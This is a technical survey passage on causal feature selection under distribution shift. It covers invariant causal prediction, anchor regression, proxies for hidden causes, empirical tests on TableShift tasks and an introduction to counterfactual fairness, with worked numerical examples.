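When each column of a data set is a named variable, such as age or blood lactate, a modeller can choose which columns a predictor may use. The right choice depends on what changes between environments. The modeller can learn about these changes from data collected in several environments or from knowledge of how the data arise.

### Testing every subset of features

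*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduces invariant causal prediction, a method that uses data from several labelled environments to look for the direct causes of an outcome $Y$. It relies on the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes being the same in every environment. This requires that nobody intervenes on $Y$ and that no hidden confounder interferes. The modeller doesn't have to know what differs between the environments.

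1. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every environment. Accept the subsets that the test does not reject.
2. Return the features that all accepted subsets have in common:

$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{accepted}}S.$$

For linear models, a fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

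The second step is cautious because several subsets may pass, and the data can't show which of them is the set of direct causes, $S^*$. If $S^*$ is among the accepted subsets, though, the intersection can only contain members of $S^*$. When each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, it follows that

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ \ge\ P(S^*\text{ accepted})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

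With $\alpha=5\%$, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any feature that is not a direct cause. The guarantee does not limit how many direct causes the method misses, and an empty output always satisfies it.

Empty outputs are common. Take again the model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, in which $X_2$ is a symptom of strength $g$. In the first environment, $X_1$ has variance one and $g=1$. With plenty of data, the result depends on how the second environment differs:

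| Change in the second environment | Accepted subsets | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ falls to 0 | $\emptyset$, $\{X_1\}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| Variance of $X_1$ rises to 4 | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |
| Both | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |

Changing the symptom alone does not change the distribution of $Y$, so the empty set passes the test and the intersection is empty. The method can find a cause only if the environments differ in something that affects the outcome. In the second row, it finds the cause but drops the symptom, although a predictor using both features would be stable and more accurate if future hospitals differ only in $X_1$.

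Redundant features can also lead to an empty output. If two kidney tests, A and B, carry nearly the same information, each may pass on its own, and the subsets $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ have no feature in common. The output is also empty if an environment changes the outcome's own mechanism, because every subset then fails. A modeller who gets an empty set therefore can't tell from the output alone whether the environments were too similar, the features too redundant or the assumptions wrong.

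The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so 50 features give more than $10^{15}$ subsets. Peters and colleagues applied the method to 4,739 American pupils with 13 recorded features to find out what influences whether a pupil gets a bachelor's degree. They treated pupils living less than ten miles from a four-year college as one environment and the rest as another. Such a split is legitimate only if the outcome does not influence the splitting variable. Of the 8,192 subsets, 1,565 passed, and only two features had effects clearly different from zero: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

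The usual shortcut is to screen the features first, but the guarantee no longer holds if the screening drops a true cause. Peters and colleagues used another algorithm to pick ten candidate causes for each gene in a dataset of 6,170 yeast genes, then tested subsets of at most three. Six of the eight causal links they could check against experiments were correct (75%), compared with about 9% for random guesses.

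No fast algorithm is likely to solve the problem in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any subset of features has the same nonzero linear regression in two environments. Unless P = NP, every algorithm that always answers this simpler question correctly takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

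In 2018, Christina Heinze-Deml and co-workers extended the method to nonlinear models by testing whether $Y$ is independent of the environment label given $X_S$. The choice of test matters a lot because a weak test accepts many subsets, which makes their intersection smaller.

A Bayesian successor replaces the intersection with probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, start with a prior $p(S)$ over subsets and compute

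$$p(S\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ p(S)\prod_{e}\prod_{i}\frac{g(y_{ei}\mid x^S_{ei})}{p_e(y_{ei}\mid x^S_{ei})},$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution fitted to environment $e$ alone and $g$ is the one fitted to all environments together. If the relation is the same everywhere, the two fits agree and the ratios are close to one. Otherwise the pooled fit explains the data less well, and the subset loses probability. The two redundant kidney tests would now share the probability instead of cancelling each other out.

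The exact calculation still goes through every subset, but Wu and colleagues also give an approximation that estimates one probability per feature. They ran it on 6,169 yeast genes without screening. Their proof that the method finds the right subset assumes that only one subset is invariant. Two subsets are invariant in the second row of the table, so the data would hardly distinguish between them and the choice would depend largely on the prior.

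### Marking unstable arrows in a causal graph

A modeller with data from only one hospital can't run these tests, but may know which parts of the process vary between hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues start from a causal graph in which the modeller marks the arrows that may change. They then look for a distribution that doesn't depend on any marked arrow, and predict from it. They sort such distributions into three levels by how precisely each can remove an arrow.

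We can turn their general example into a small medical graph by borrowing variable names from their sepsis study. Age influences sepsis, which influences both the lactate level in the blood and whether a doctor orders a lactate test. A result exists only if a doctor orders the test. An unrecorded chronic illness raises both the risk of sepsis and the chance of a test. The arrow from sepsis to the test order is unstable because hospitals differ in how quickly they suspect sepsis.

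Consider patients of one age, with invented numbers. A fifth of them have the chronic illness. Sepsis affects 30% of these and 5% of the rest, which makes 10% overall. Lactate is high in 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. The hospital tests 90% of the patients who have sepsis. Among patients without sepsis, it tests 60% of those with the chronic illness and 10% of the rest. For a patient with a high lactate result, the levels give these probabilities of sepsis:

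| Distribution | Arrows removed | Information retained | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | None | Everything, including the unstable arrow | 77% |
| Level 1, conditional: $P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{age})$ | All those to the order and the result | Age | 10% |
| Level 2, interventional: $P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{age},\text{result},do(\text{order}))$ | Both arrows into the order | Age and the lactate result | 40% |
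| Level 3, counterfactual | Only sepsis → order | Age, the result and the link through the chronic illness | 60% |

Level 1 is ordinary feature selection. It has to drop the lactate result as well as the test order, because a result shows that somebody ordered the test. Level 2 treats the order as if someone had imposed it from outside, so the order carries no information about sepsis but the result still does. This intervention also removes the arrow from the chronic illness to the order, although that arrow is stable. Level 3 keeps the arrow by using whether a doctor would have ordered the test if the patient had not had sepsis. If the doctor would have, the patient is more likely to have the chronic illness and therefore more likely to have sepsis.

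At levels 2 and 3, a stable model gives the same probabilities at every hospital, but they can be wrong for a hospital whose test-ordering policy differs from the one they were computed for. Among patients with high lactate, the 40% is the actual frequency of sepsis only at a hospital that tests everyone, and the 60% only at one where orders depend on the chronic illness but not on sepsis. The level 1 answer is the actual frequency of sepsis at that age in every hospital.

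The higher levels also need more knowledge. A modeller can always estimate a level 1 distribution from the training data. Hidden confounding can make a level 2 distribution impossible to estimate, though not in this example, where the records show how lactate behaves in tested patients with and without sepsis. We could calculate the level 3 figure of 60% only because we specified how the unrecorded illness works. With real data, a modeller would need assumptions about the form of the equations, and some counterfactual claims can't be checked even by experiment. The extra precision may not help either. The worst-case sepsis model described earlier, a level 3 model, had a narrow advantage, while the stable level 2 model looked better on average.

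This approach depends on having the right graph. One missing or reversed arrow can make an unstable distribution look stable, and Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a complete graph gets harder as the number of variables grows. If the data leave several graphs possible, a cautious modeller would want a distribution that is stable in all of them. But unlike tests across environments, a graph can protect against a change that none of the training hospitals has undergone.

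### Anchor regression

Dropping a feature entirely is drastic when it is only slightly unstable. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photographs, where the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A strict invariance method discards the background, even though it would help in any new environment where it matches the animal more than half the time.

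Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, lets the modeller choose how much stability to pay for. Besides the features and the outcome, it needs a variable $A$, the anchor, that no other variable in the model influences and that accounts for differences within the training data. The label of the hospital can serve as an anchor. With all variables centred at zero, the method chooses the coefficients

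$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ E\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

$P_A$ replaces a quantity by its best linear prediction from $A$, and $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the quantity unchanged. When $A$ is the hospital label, this prediction is the hospital's average. The first term therefore measures how much the errors vary within hospitals. The second is large if the model predicts too high or too low for a hospital as a whole, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on such errors.

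With $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. With $\gamma=0$, the method ignores differences between hospital averages. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method brings the average error in every hospital as close to zero as possible, which economists call instrumental variables regression. The method takes little compute for any $\gamma$ because it amounts to ordinary regression on transformed data.

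Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden confounder $H$:

$$H=U_H,\qquad X=A+H+U_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+U_Y,$$

where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the noise terms are independent and normal with variance one. The solution is $b^\gamma=1+2/(2+\gamma)$, which falls from 2 at $\gamma=0$ through 1.67 for ordinary regression towards the causal coefficient, 1. Suppose a new environment shifts $X$ by $t$ instead of by $A$. The mean squared errors are then:

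| Shift $t$ | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ (ordinary) | $\gamma=5$ | $\gamma\to\infty$ (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 28 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error for shifts of any size, but it beats the compromise at $\gamma=5$ only when the shift is larger than about 3.5, compared with 1 in the training data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error over a set of shifts. In this example, the set contains all shifts of $X$ up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the size of those in training, so $\gamma=5$ protects against shifts up to about 2.24.

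This protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produces in the training data. Suppose the anchor acts on the hidden confounder instead, so that $H=A+U_H$ and $X=H+U_X$. As $\gamma$ grows, the coefficient now approaches 3 and moves away from the causal value. This improves prediction under shifts in $H$, because the most stable predictor need not be the causal one when a hidden confounder shifts. If a new environment shifts $H$ by $t$, the coefficient 3 has an error of 5 whatever $t$ is, while the causal coefficient has an error of $5+4t^2$.

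The modeller still has to choose $\gamma$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend holding out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire hospitals or days, and picking the value that minimises a high percentile of the error across them, such as the 90th. This works if future differences resemble those in the training data. In a test on bicycle rentals in Washington, with the date as the anchor, their method reduced the 90th percentile of the daily error by about 10% compared with ordinary regression.

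Anchor regression changes the weights of features but does not usually remove any. Gu and colleagues' method can do both. It adds a penalty to the pooled regression,

$$\gamma\sum_j w_j\,|b_j|,$$

where $w_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes feature $j$. Unstable features therefore cost more, and a large enough penalty sets their coefficients to exactly zero. At $\gamma=0$ the result is pooled regression, and for large $\gamma$ it is the causal solution, provided that the data meet certain conditions. The problem's hardness has not gone away: computing sharper weights means searching larger groups of features, so the method is fast only when small groups are enough.

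### Proxies for unobserved causes

In the examples so far, the causes themselves were among the columns. Medical records more often contain proxies, such as blood markers that reflect an underlying condition. Suppose that in the model $X_1\to Y$ we observe only $W=X_1+U_W$, where the noise has variance one. If the variance of $X_1$ rises from 1 to 4, the slope of $Y$ on $W$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject $\{W\}$, even though the proxy is useful. The error of a model that keeps predicting $0.5W$ rises from 1.5 to 2.25, while the error of one that ignores $W$ rises from 2 to 5.

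In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) study the case where all direct causes and effects of the outcome are hidden. No set of proxies is then fully invariant, so they try to reduce the remaining dependence on the environment. They measure this dependence by the conditional mutual information $I(Y:M\mid X)$, which is the information the changing influences $M$ provide about the outcome $Y$ beyond what the features $X$ already provide.

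A proxy for a hidden cause is good by this measure, because it partly blocks the path from the changing influence through the cause to the outcome. A proxy for an effect is bad if the effect's mechanism changes, because the effect is then a collider between the outcome and the changing influence. Many proxies are ambiguous because they reflect both hidden causes and hidden effects.

The method first sorts the proxies by whether they are correlated among people with the same outcome. Proxies for the same hidden variable remain correlated, while a proxy for a cause and a proxy for an effect do not. An expert labels a few proxies as good or bad, and the method extends each label to the proxies correlated with them. Any proxy that receives both labels is ambiguous.

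Causal information splitting then tries to extract the useful part of the ambiguous proxies. The modeller trains a separate auxiliary model for each value of the outcome to predict a good proxy from the ambiguous ones. Given the outcome, the good proxy is independent of the unstable hidden effects, so information about those effects does not help the auxiliary model predict it. The outcome is unknown at prediction time, so the final predictor uses the outputs of all the auxiliary models, along with the good proxies.

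The proof that this does no harm requires that the hidden variables do not directly influence one another, and that the proxies do not either. It also requires that an ambiguous proxy can be separated into a good and a bad component. Mazaheri and colleagues call separability their strongest assumption, and without it some unstable information may remain.

They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on data from 2019 and tested on data from 2021, after the pandemic had changed commuting and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Education was the good proxy, and commuting time and Medicaid status were the ambiguous ones. Across nine states, the average accuracy was 69.8% with the extracted features, 69.2% with education alone and 68.8% with all three original features. In four of the nine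 states, the model with all three original features was still the most accurate.

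## Do causal features generalize better in practice?

Nastl and Hardt tested causal feature selection on 16 prediction tasks with real tabular data. They trained some models on causal features and others on all available features, then compared their accuracy in an environment not used in training. The causal features did not give higher accuracy on any task. How widely this result applies depends on the reason for it, because some explanations apply only to these data sets and others to almost any table about people.

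### The tasks and the sorting of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Josh Gardner and co-workers published in 2023 to measure how models for tabular data cope with distribution shift. Each task has a yes-or-no outcome and a rule that splits the data into environments and reserves at least one for testing. The other two tasks predict poverty and the use of medical care. Six of the TableShift tasks show how varied the splits are:

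| Outcome | Environments differ in | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US region | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | No high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
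| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answer in a learning program (ASSISTments) | School | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for the intensive-care data, a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. Anti-causal features are those that the outcome almost certainly affects.

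The diabetes task has 25 features from a health survey, and its environments are racial groups. Four features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status (marital stress appears to raise the risk). Thirteen more were arguably causal, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, and a diagnosis can lead people to eat better. Six features were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke and health insurance, which people with expensive treatment have a reason to buy.

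The strict causal set therefore omits obesity, a major cause of type 2 diabetes. The minimax result concerns the full set of direct causes, and the strict set probably doesn't contain all of them. The arguably causal set comes closer but may include some effects.

### What the models achieved

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, from boosted trees to neural networks, with 50 settings each, for a total of about 42,000 models in the main results. They chose the settings by accuracy in the training environments, so no data from the test environment influenced the training.

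Models using all features had the best accuracy in both the old and the new environments in all 16 tasks, although some differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Models using only causal features were never significantly more accurate. The arguably causal features beat the strict set in all 16 tasks, with the same caveat. In seven tasks, models using only causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody.

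The causal models also lacked the added stability that might have made their lower accuracy acceptable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the old environment to the new one when models used all features. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same outcome for every patient.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. In all five, a model using only these features was no better in the training environments than a constant prediction, and in two it did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. One reason may be that accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a predicted probability falls. If a past stroke raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 30%, the best guess is still "no diabetes", so using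 that feature alone doesn't improve accuracy. But it can change the prediction for someone whose other features already put the risk at 40%.

Methods designed to find causal or invariant relations did not help. Eight tasks had enough training environments for causal training methods such as invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation of the features whose best classifier is the same in every environment. None of these methods improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal relations from independence tests, did so in four of 14. It identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes and the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although in both cases the effect more plausibly runs the other way. Another algorithm,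 run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

### Sorting errors and the exception

Anyone who sorts features by hand will make mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models, mostly to see whether such mistakes mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments was the only task in which any subset clearly beat the full set of features in the new environment.

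That task is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly at the first attempt. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether the pupil gets the answer right, so here accuracy improved when the model ignored a cause. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differs a lot between the training schools and the test schools. A flexible model may have had too little data on skills that were rare in training.

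### Mild shifts

A causal predictor minimizes the worst-case error when the features can change without limit, and natural shifts may be far from that. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. In the new environment, the causes and one symptom shift by an amount $t$, measured in standard deviations of the noise, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The mean squared errors are:

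| Features | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | $1$ |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ |
| All four | $1/3+t^2/9$ |

Using all the features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and it beats using the causes alone until about 2.4. The causes alone are not the best choice at any size of shift.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested how the severity of a shift affects performance by adding artificial shifts to medical data. Methods designed for new environments beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the misleading correlation was extreme. In that case, the ordinary model relied entirely on the correlation and did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. The special methods still did much worse than a model that ignored the correlation. So mild shifts explain part of the causal methods'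 poor results, but these methods also performed poorly under the conditions meant to favour them.

Salaudeen and co-workers argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the correlations it relies on intact. If so, we cannot learn from the 16 tasks what happens when those correlations break. But TableShift's splits, between regions, schools and types of insurance, resemble changes that many real models will face. Anyone who wants to drop informative features on such data needs a specific reason to expect a more harmful shift.

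### When the best classifier stays the same

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation, that the environments may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Suppose the new distribution is a reweighted version of the old one, with positive weights that depend only on the features. This is covariate shift, which leaves the probability of the outcome given the features unchanged. A classifier that picks the more probable outcome for every $x$ in the old environment is then also the best one in the new. With few features and plenty of data, boosted trees can come close to this classifier, so it makes sense to give them every feature.

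Nastl and Hardt state this for positive reweightings in general, but it can fail if the weights depend on the outcome. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk, or odds of 1.5. If cases get half as much weight as non-cases in the new environment, the odds fall to 0.75 and the risk to 43%, so the best prediction changes from "yes" to "no".

Accuracy also scores only yes-or-no predictions, so it can miss large changes in risk. If a patient's risk is 90% at one hospital and 60% at another, the best yes-or-no prediction is the same at both, although a doctor might treat the two cases very differently. The study's secondary measure, balanced accuracy, gives cases and non-cases equal weight but has the same limitation. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the predicted probabilities would be right in a new environment.

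### Missing causes and their proxies

Surveys and hospital records rarely contain every cause of an outcome. When Nastl and Hardt removed features one by one, they found that some with no obvious causal role mattered a good deal. Income predictions for a new region got worse without marital status or insurance through an employer. Both reflect a person's economic and social position, which affects income but is not fully recorded in the survey.

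Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such a proxy helps. In their example, $H$ is a hidden cause, $C$ an observed cause and $W$ a proxy:

$$W=H-C+U_W,\qquad Y=H+C+U_Y,$$

where $H$, $C$ and the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance one. Predicting from $C$ alone has an error of 2. Adding the proxy gives the predictor $(3C+W)/2$, with an error of 1.5.

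If the average of the hidden cause rises by $m$ in a new environment, the errors become $2+m^2$ without the proxy and $1.5+m^2/4$ with it. The proxy helps more after this shift because it reflects part of the change in $H$. If the proxy itself becomes noisier, with extra variance $\delta^2$, the error without it stays at 2 and the error with it rises to $1.5+\delta^2/4$, so using the proxy does harm once $\delta^2$ exceeds 2. The argument for using only causes assumes shifts like this change in the proxy's noise, but when a cause is missing, shifts in the hidden cause are possible too.

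### Hidden confounding shift

A missing cause does more damage if it also affects the observed features. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame this for the surprising success of ordinary training. Let $U$ be a hidden confounder. What a model can learn about the outcome from the features is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X).$$

Even if $P(Y\mid X,U)$ is the same everywhere, $P(Y\mid X)$ generally changes when the distribution of the hidden confounder $U$ does. Under this hidden confounding shift, a method that looks for an invariant relation among the observed variables may find nothing useful.

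Reddy and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the pooled data. The outcome increases with $X$ in every environment, but the pooled trend is negative because the average of $U$ differs between environments. A linear regression on $X$ alone learned the negative slope, and invariant risk minimization and two other robust training methods behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment's $X$ values, such as their mean and quantiles, recovered the positive slope. A proxy for $U$ also improved prediction in new environments.

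A made-up example with numbers shows what this means for causal features. Let $X$ be hours of extra tuition, $Y$ a test score, and $U$ the disadvantage of a school district, which is the same for all its pupils. Disadvantaged districts offer more tuition:

$$X=U+V,\qquad Y=X-2U+\varepsilon,$$

where $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent noise with variance one. Across the training districts, $U$ has mean zero and variance 9. The new district has $U=6$.

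| Predictor | Error in training districts | Error in the new district |
|---|---|---|
| The average score, for everybody | 11 | 38 |
| Tuition with its true effect, $X$ | 37 | 145 |
| Tuition with the fitted slope, $-0.8X$ | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Tuition and a noisy measure of disadvantage | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Tuition and the district's average tuition | 1 | 1 |

The fitted slope has the wrong sign, so using it to decide whether to offer tuition would do harm. But it predicts much better than the true effect does, because tuition also indicates disadvantage. The last predictor works so well because average tuition equals disadvantage in this example. It requires data on many pupils in the new district, but not their scores.

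The general theory of Reddy and colleagues is less convincing than the simulation. They measure the quality of a prediction $\hat Y$ by its mutual information with the outcome. With $E$ for the environment, and a prediction computed from $X$, their decomposition simplifies to

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(X;Y\mid E)+\big[I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid X)\big]-I(X;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

The first term is the information the features carry about the outcome within environments, and the last is the information the model does not use. The bracket does not vanish in general under hidden confounding shift. Reddy and colleagues argue that it does, at least when all the features are causes or all are effects, and conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment. As a counterexample, suppose $U$ has one value per environment and determines both $X$ and $Y$. Then $X$ can predict $Y$ perfectly although neither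 varies within an environment, and all of the information is in the bracket.

Their evidence from real data is also mixed. On eight TableShift data sets, they estimated how strongly the environment is related to the features, to the outcome, and to each given the other. All four measures were above zero everywhere, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding shift. But the estimates of concept shift, $I(Y;E\mid X)$, cannot be right. Seven of the eight are around 2, and a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information. The four quantities must also satisfy

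$$I(X;E)+I(Y;E\mid X)=I(Y;E)+I(X;E\mid Y).$$

For hospital readmission, the published figures add up to 2.13 on the left and 0.18 on the right. If we trust the other three measures, concept shift ranges from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health coverage, so it would be slight in some tasks, as the reweighting explanation requires, and considerable in others.

Concept shift also does not prove that there is a hidden confounder. Reddy and colleagues mention that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These rules change how the outcome comes about, even if they don't affect the features.

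Their accuracy figures are more informative. These are averages for boosted trees, using the feature sets from Nastl and Hardt:

| Features | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from moving to the arguably causal set. A simple neural network did slightly better in new environments with that set (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). So there is strong evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence for adding features that have no plausible effect on the outcome.

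### Reported successes

In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) report that selecting causal variables helps prediction in intensive care. Their system, cDEEP, predicts six outcomes, including sepsis, kidney injury and death, from two large American databases. They trained it on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on older ones. A version that used only "causal" variables matched or beat invariant risk minimization and three other methods in most comparisons, although those methods used all 39 variables. A second split, by date of admission, gave similar results.

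However, Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of cDEEP on all the variables, and it did better than the version trained on the causal variables. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of feature choice, and its result agrees with Nastl and Hardt.

The word "causal" also means something different in cDEEP. The network is trained with a penalty for each variable it keeps, and a variable counts as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction. This criterion, a form of Granger causality, selects useful predictors whether they cause the outcome or result from it. For kidney injury, one of the selected variables is creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail and that doctors use to diagnose the injury. Nastl and Hardt's sorting rules would probably classify it as anti-causal. cDEEP does show that a model can drop many of its inputs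 and remain competitive with other methods, which is valuable when each input requires another blood test.

Two methods from 2026 report gains on other tabular datasets. *CAFE* (2026) constructs new features from existing ones, guided by an estimated causal graph that it can overrule. Under artificial shifts that left the outcome's mechanism unchanged, its performance dropped a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods guided by correlations. On census data from another state or a later year, it kept 91.4 to 95.2% of its original performance. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for subsets of features whose prediction error is low on average and varies little between environments, and reports better predictions under shift than competing methods. Both results support considering stability when building or choosing features. They are compatible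 with the failure of the strict causal sets because neither method is limited to known causes.

Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical problems where causal modelling may be useful. One is the pneumonia model that misjudged patients with asthma. In the other, Nestor and co-workers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance fell sharply when the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, but much less if the researchers had first used expert definitions to group different recordings of the same bodily quantity. Knowledge of how the data arise helped here, but the researchers did not need to separate causes from effects.

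### Using data from the new environment

If the best features depend on the shift, a modeller can wait to choose them until some data from the new environment arrive. Zuo and Wang do this without outcome data from that environment. Their method learns from many training environments which changes in the features, such as a rise in the proxy's variance, indicate that a proxy has become unreliable. It improved on fixed sets of features in simulations and two applications, but only slightly in the one that predicted income from census data. They also prove that the modeller cannot determine the right choice from any summary of the features if a change in the hidden cause and a change in the proxy affect the features in the same way but require different choices.

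Kostin and colleagues use a few new cases with known outcomes. They prove that telling a better model from a worse one takes a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two models' errors. Large shifts make this easier, because they make the unstable models much worse. In the skin cancer example, four cases were enough to find a good model when the shift was very small or very large, even for a version of the method that used no causal knowledge and compared all 16 subsets. At medium shifts, four cases were too few, and the method did worse the more subsets it compared. Causal knowledge helped there by reducing the number of subsets. With eight cases, the method's error was much closer to that of the stable features.

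## Counterfactual fairness

Group fairness metrics compare whole groups, so they can't show whether one person's prediction depends on that person's race or sex. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a criterion for individuals: a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Working out that hypothetical prediction requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the person's record.

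Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other recorded features, and $U$ the background variables, which none of the recorded variables influence. Write $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)$ for the prediction that a person with background $U$ would get if their attribute were $a'$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $a$,

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

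for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. Both sides use what we know about the actual person, $X=x$ and $A=a$. They differ only in the group for which we compute the prediction.

### Computing what would have happened

Suppose that a test score depends on preparation $U$ and on group $A$, which is 0 or 1:

$$X=U-10A.$$

Members of group 1 score ten points lower than equally prepared members of group 0, perhaps because the questions assume a background that is more common in group 0. If a person in group 1 scored 60, we can work out what they would have scored in group 0 in three steps:

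1. Infer the person's background variables from the record (abduction). Here $60=U-10$, so $U=70$.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set $A=0$ and leave the other equations as they were.
3. Recompute everything that follows from the attribute (prediction). The score becomes 70.

A predictor that returns the score $X$ gives this person 60 in the actual case and 70 in the hypothetical one, so it fails the criterion. A predictor that returns $X+10A$ passes. It gives 70 in both cases because $X+10A$ equals $U$, the person's preparation, which does not change when the group is changed.

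A record rarely determines the background variables exactly. If luck also affected the score, many combinations of preparation and luck would fit a score of 60. The first step would then give a probability distribution over these combinations, and the third step would give a distribution over predictions, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

The first step can also give people with identical scores different predictions. Someone in group 0 who scored 60 has a preparation of 60, and the fair predictor returns 60 for that person but 70 for the person in group 1.

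### Weaker requirements

The simplest alternative, called fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected attribute out of the model. This doesn't work in the test example because group membership already affects the score, and correcting for that effect requires knowing the group.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term corrects the estimate of aggression for that group's preference for red cars. This no longer holds if the protected attribute affects the outcome itself. If discrimination makes women less successful after university,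 a regression on academic record and gender will predict less success for women and fail the criterion.

Another alternative is to require that changing the attribute leave the average prediction across the population unchanged:

$$E[\hat Y\mid do(A=0)]=E[\hat Y\mid do(A=1)].$$

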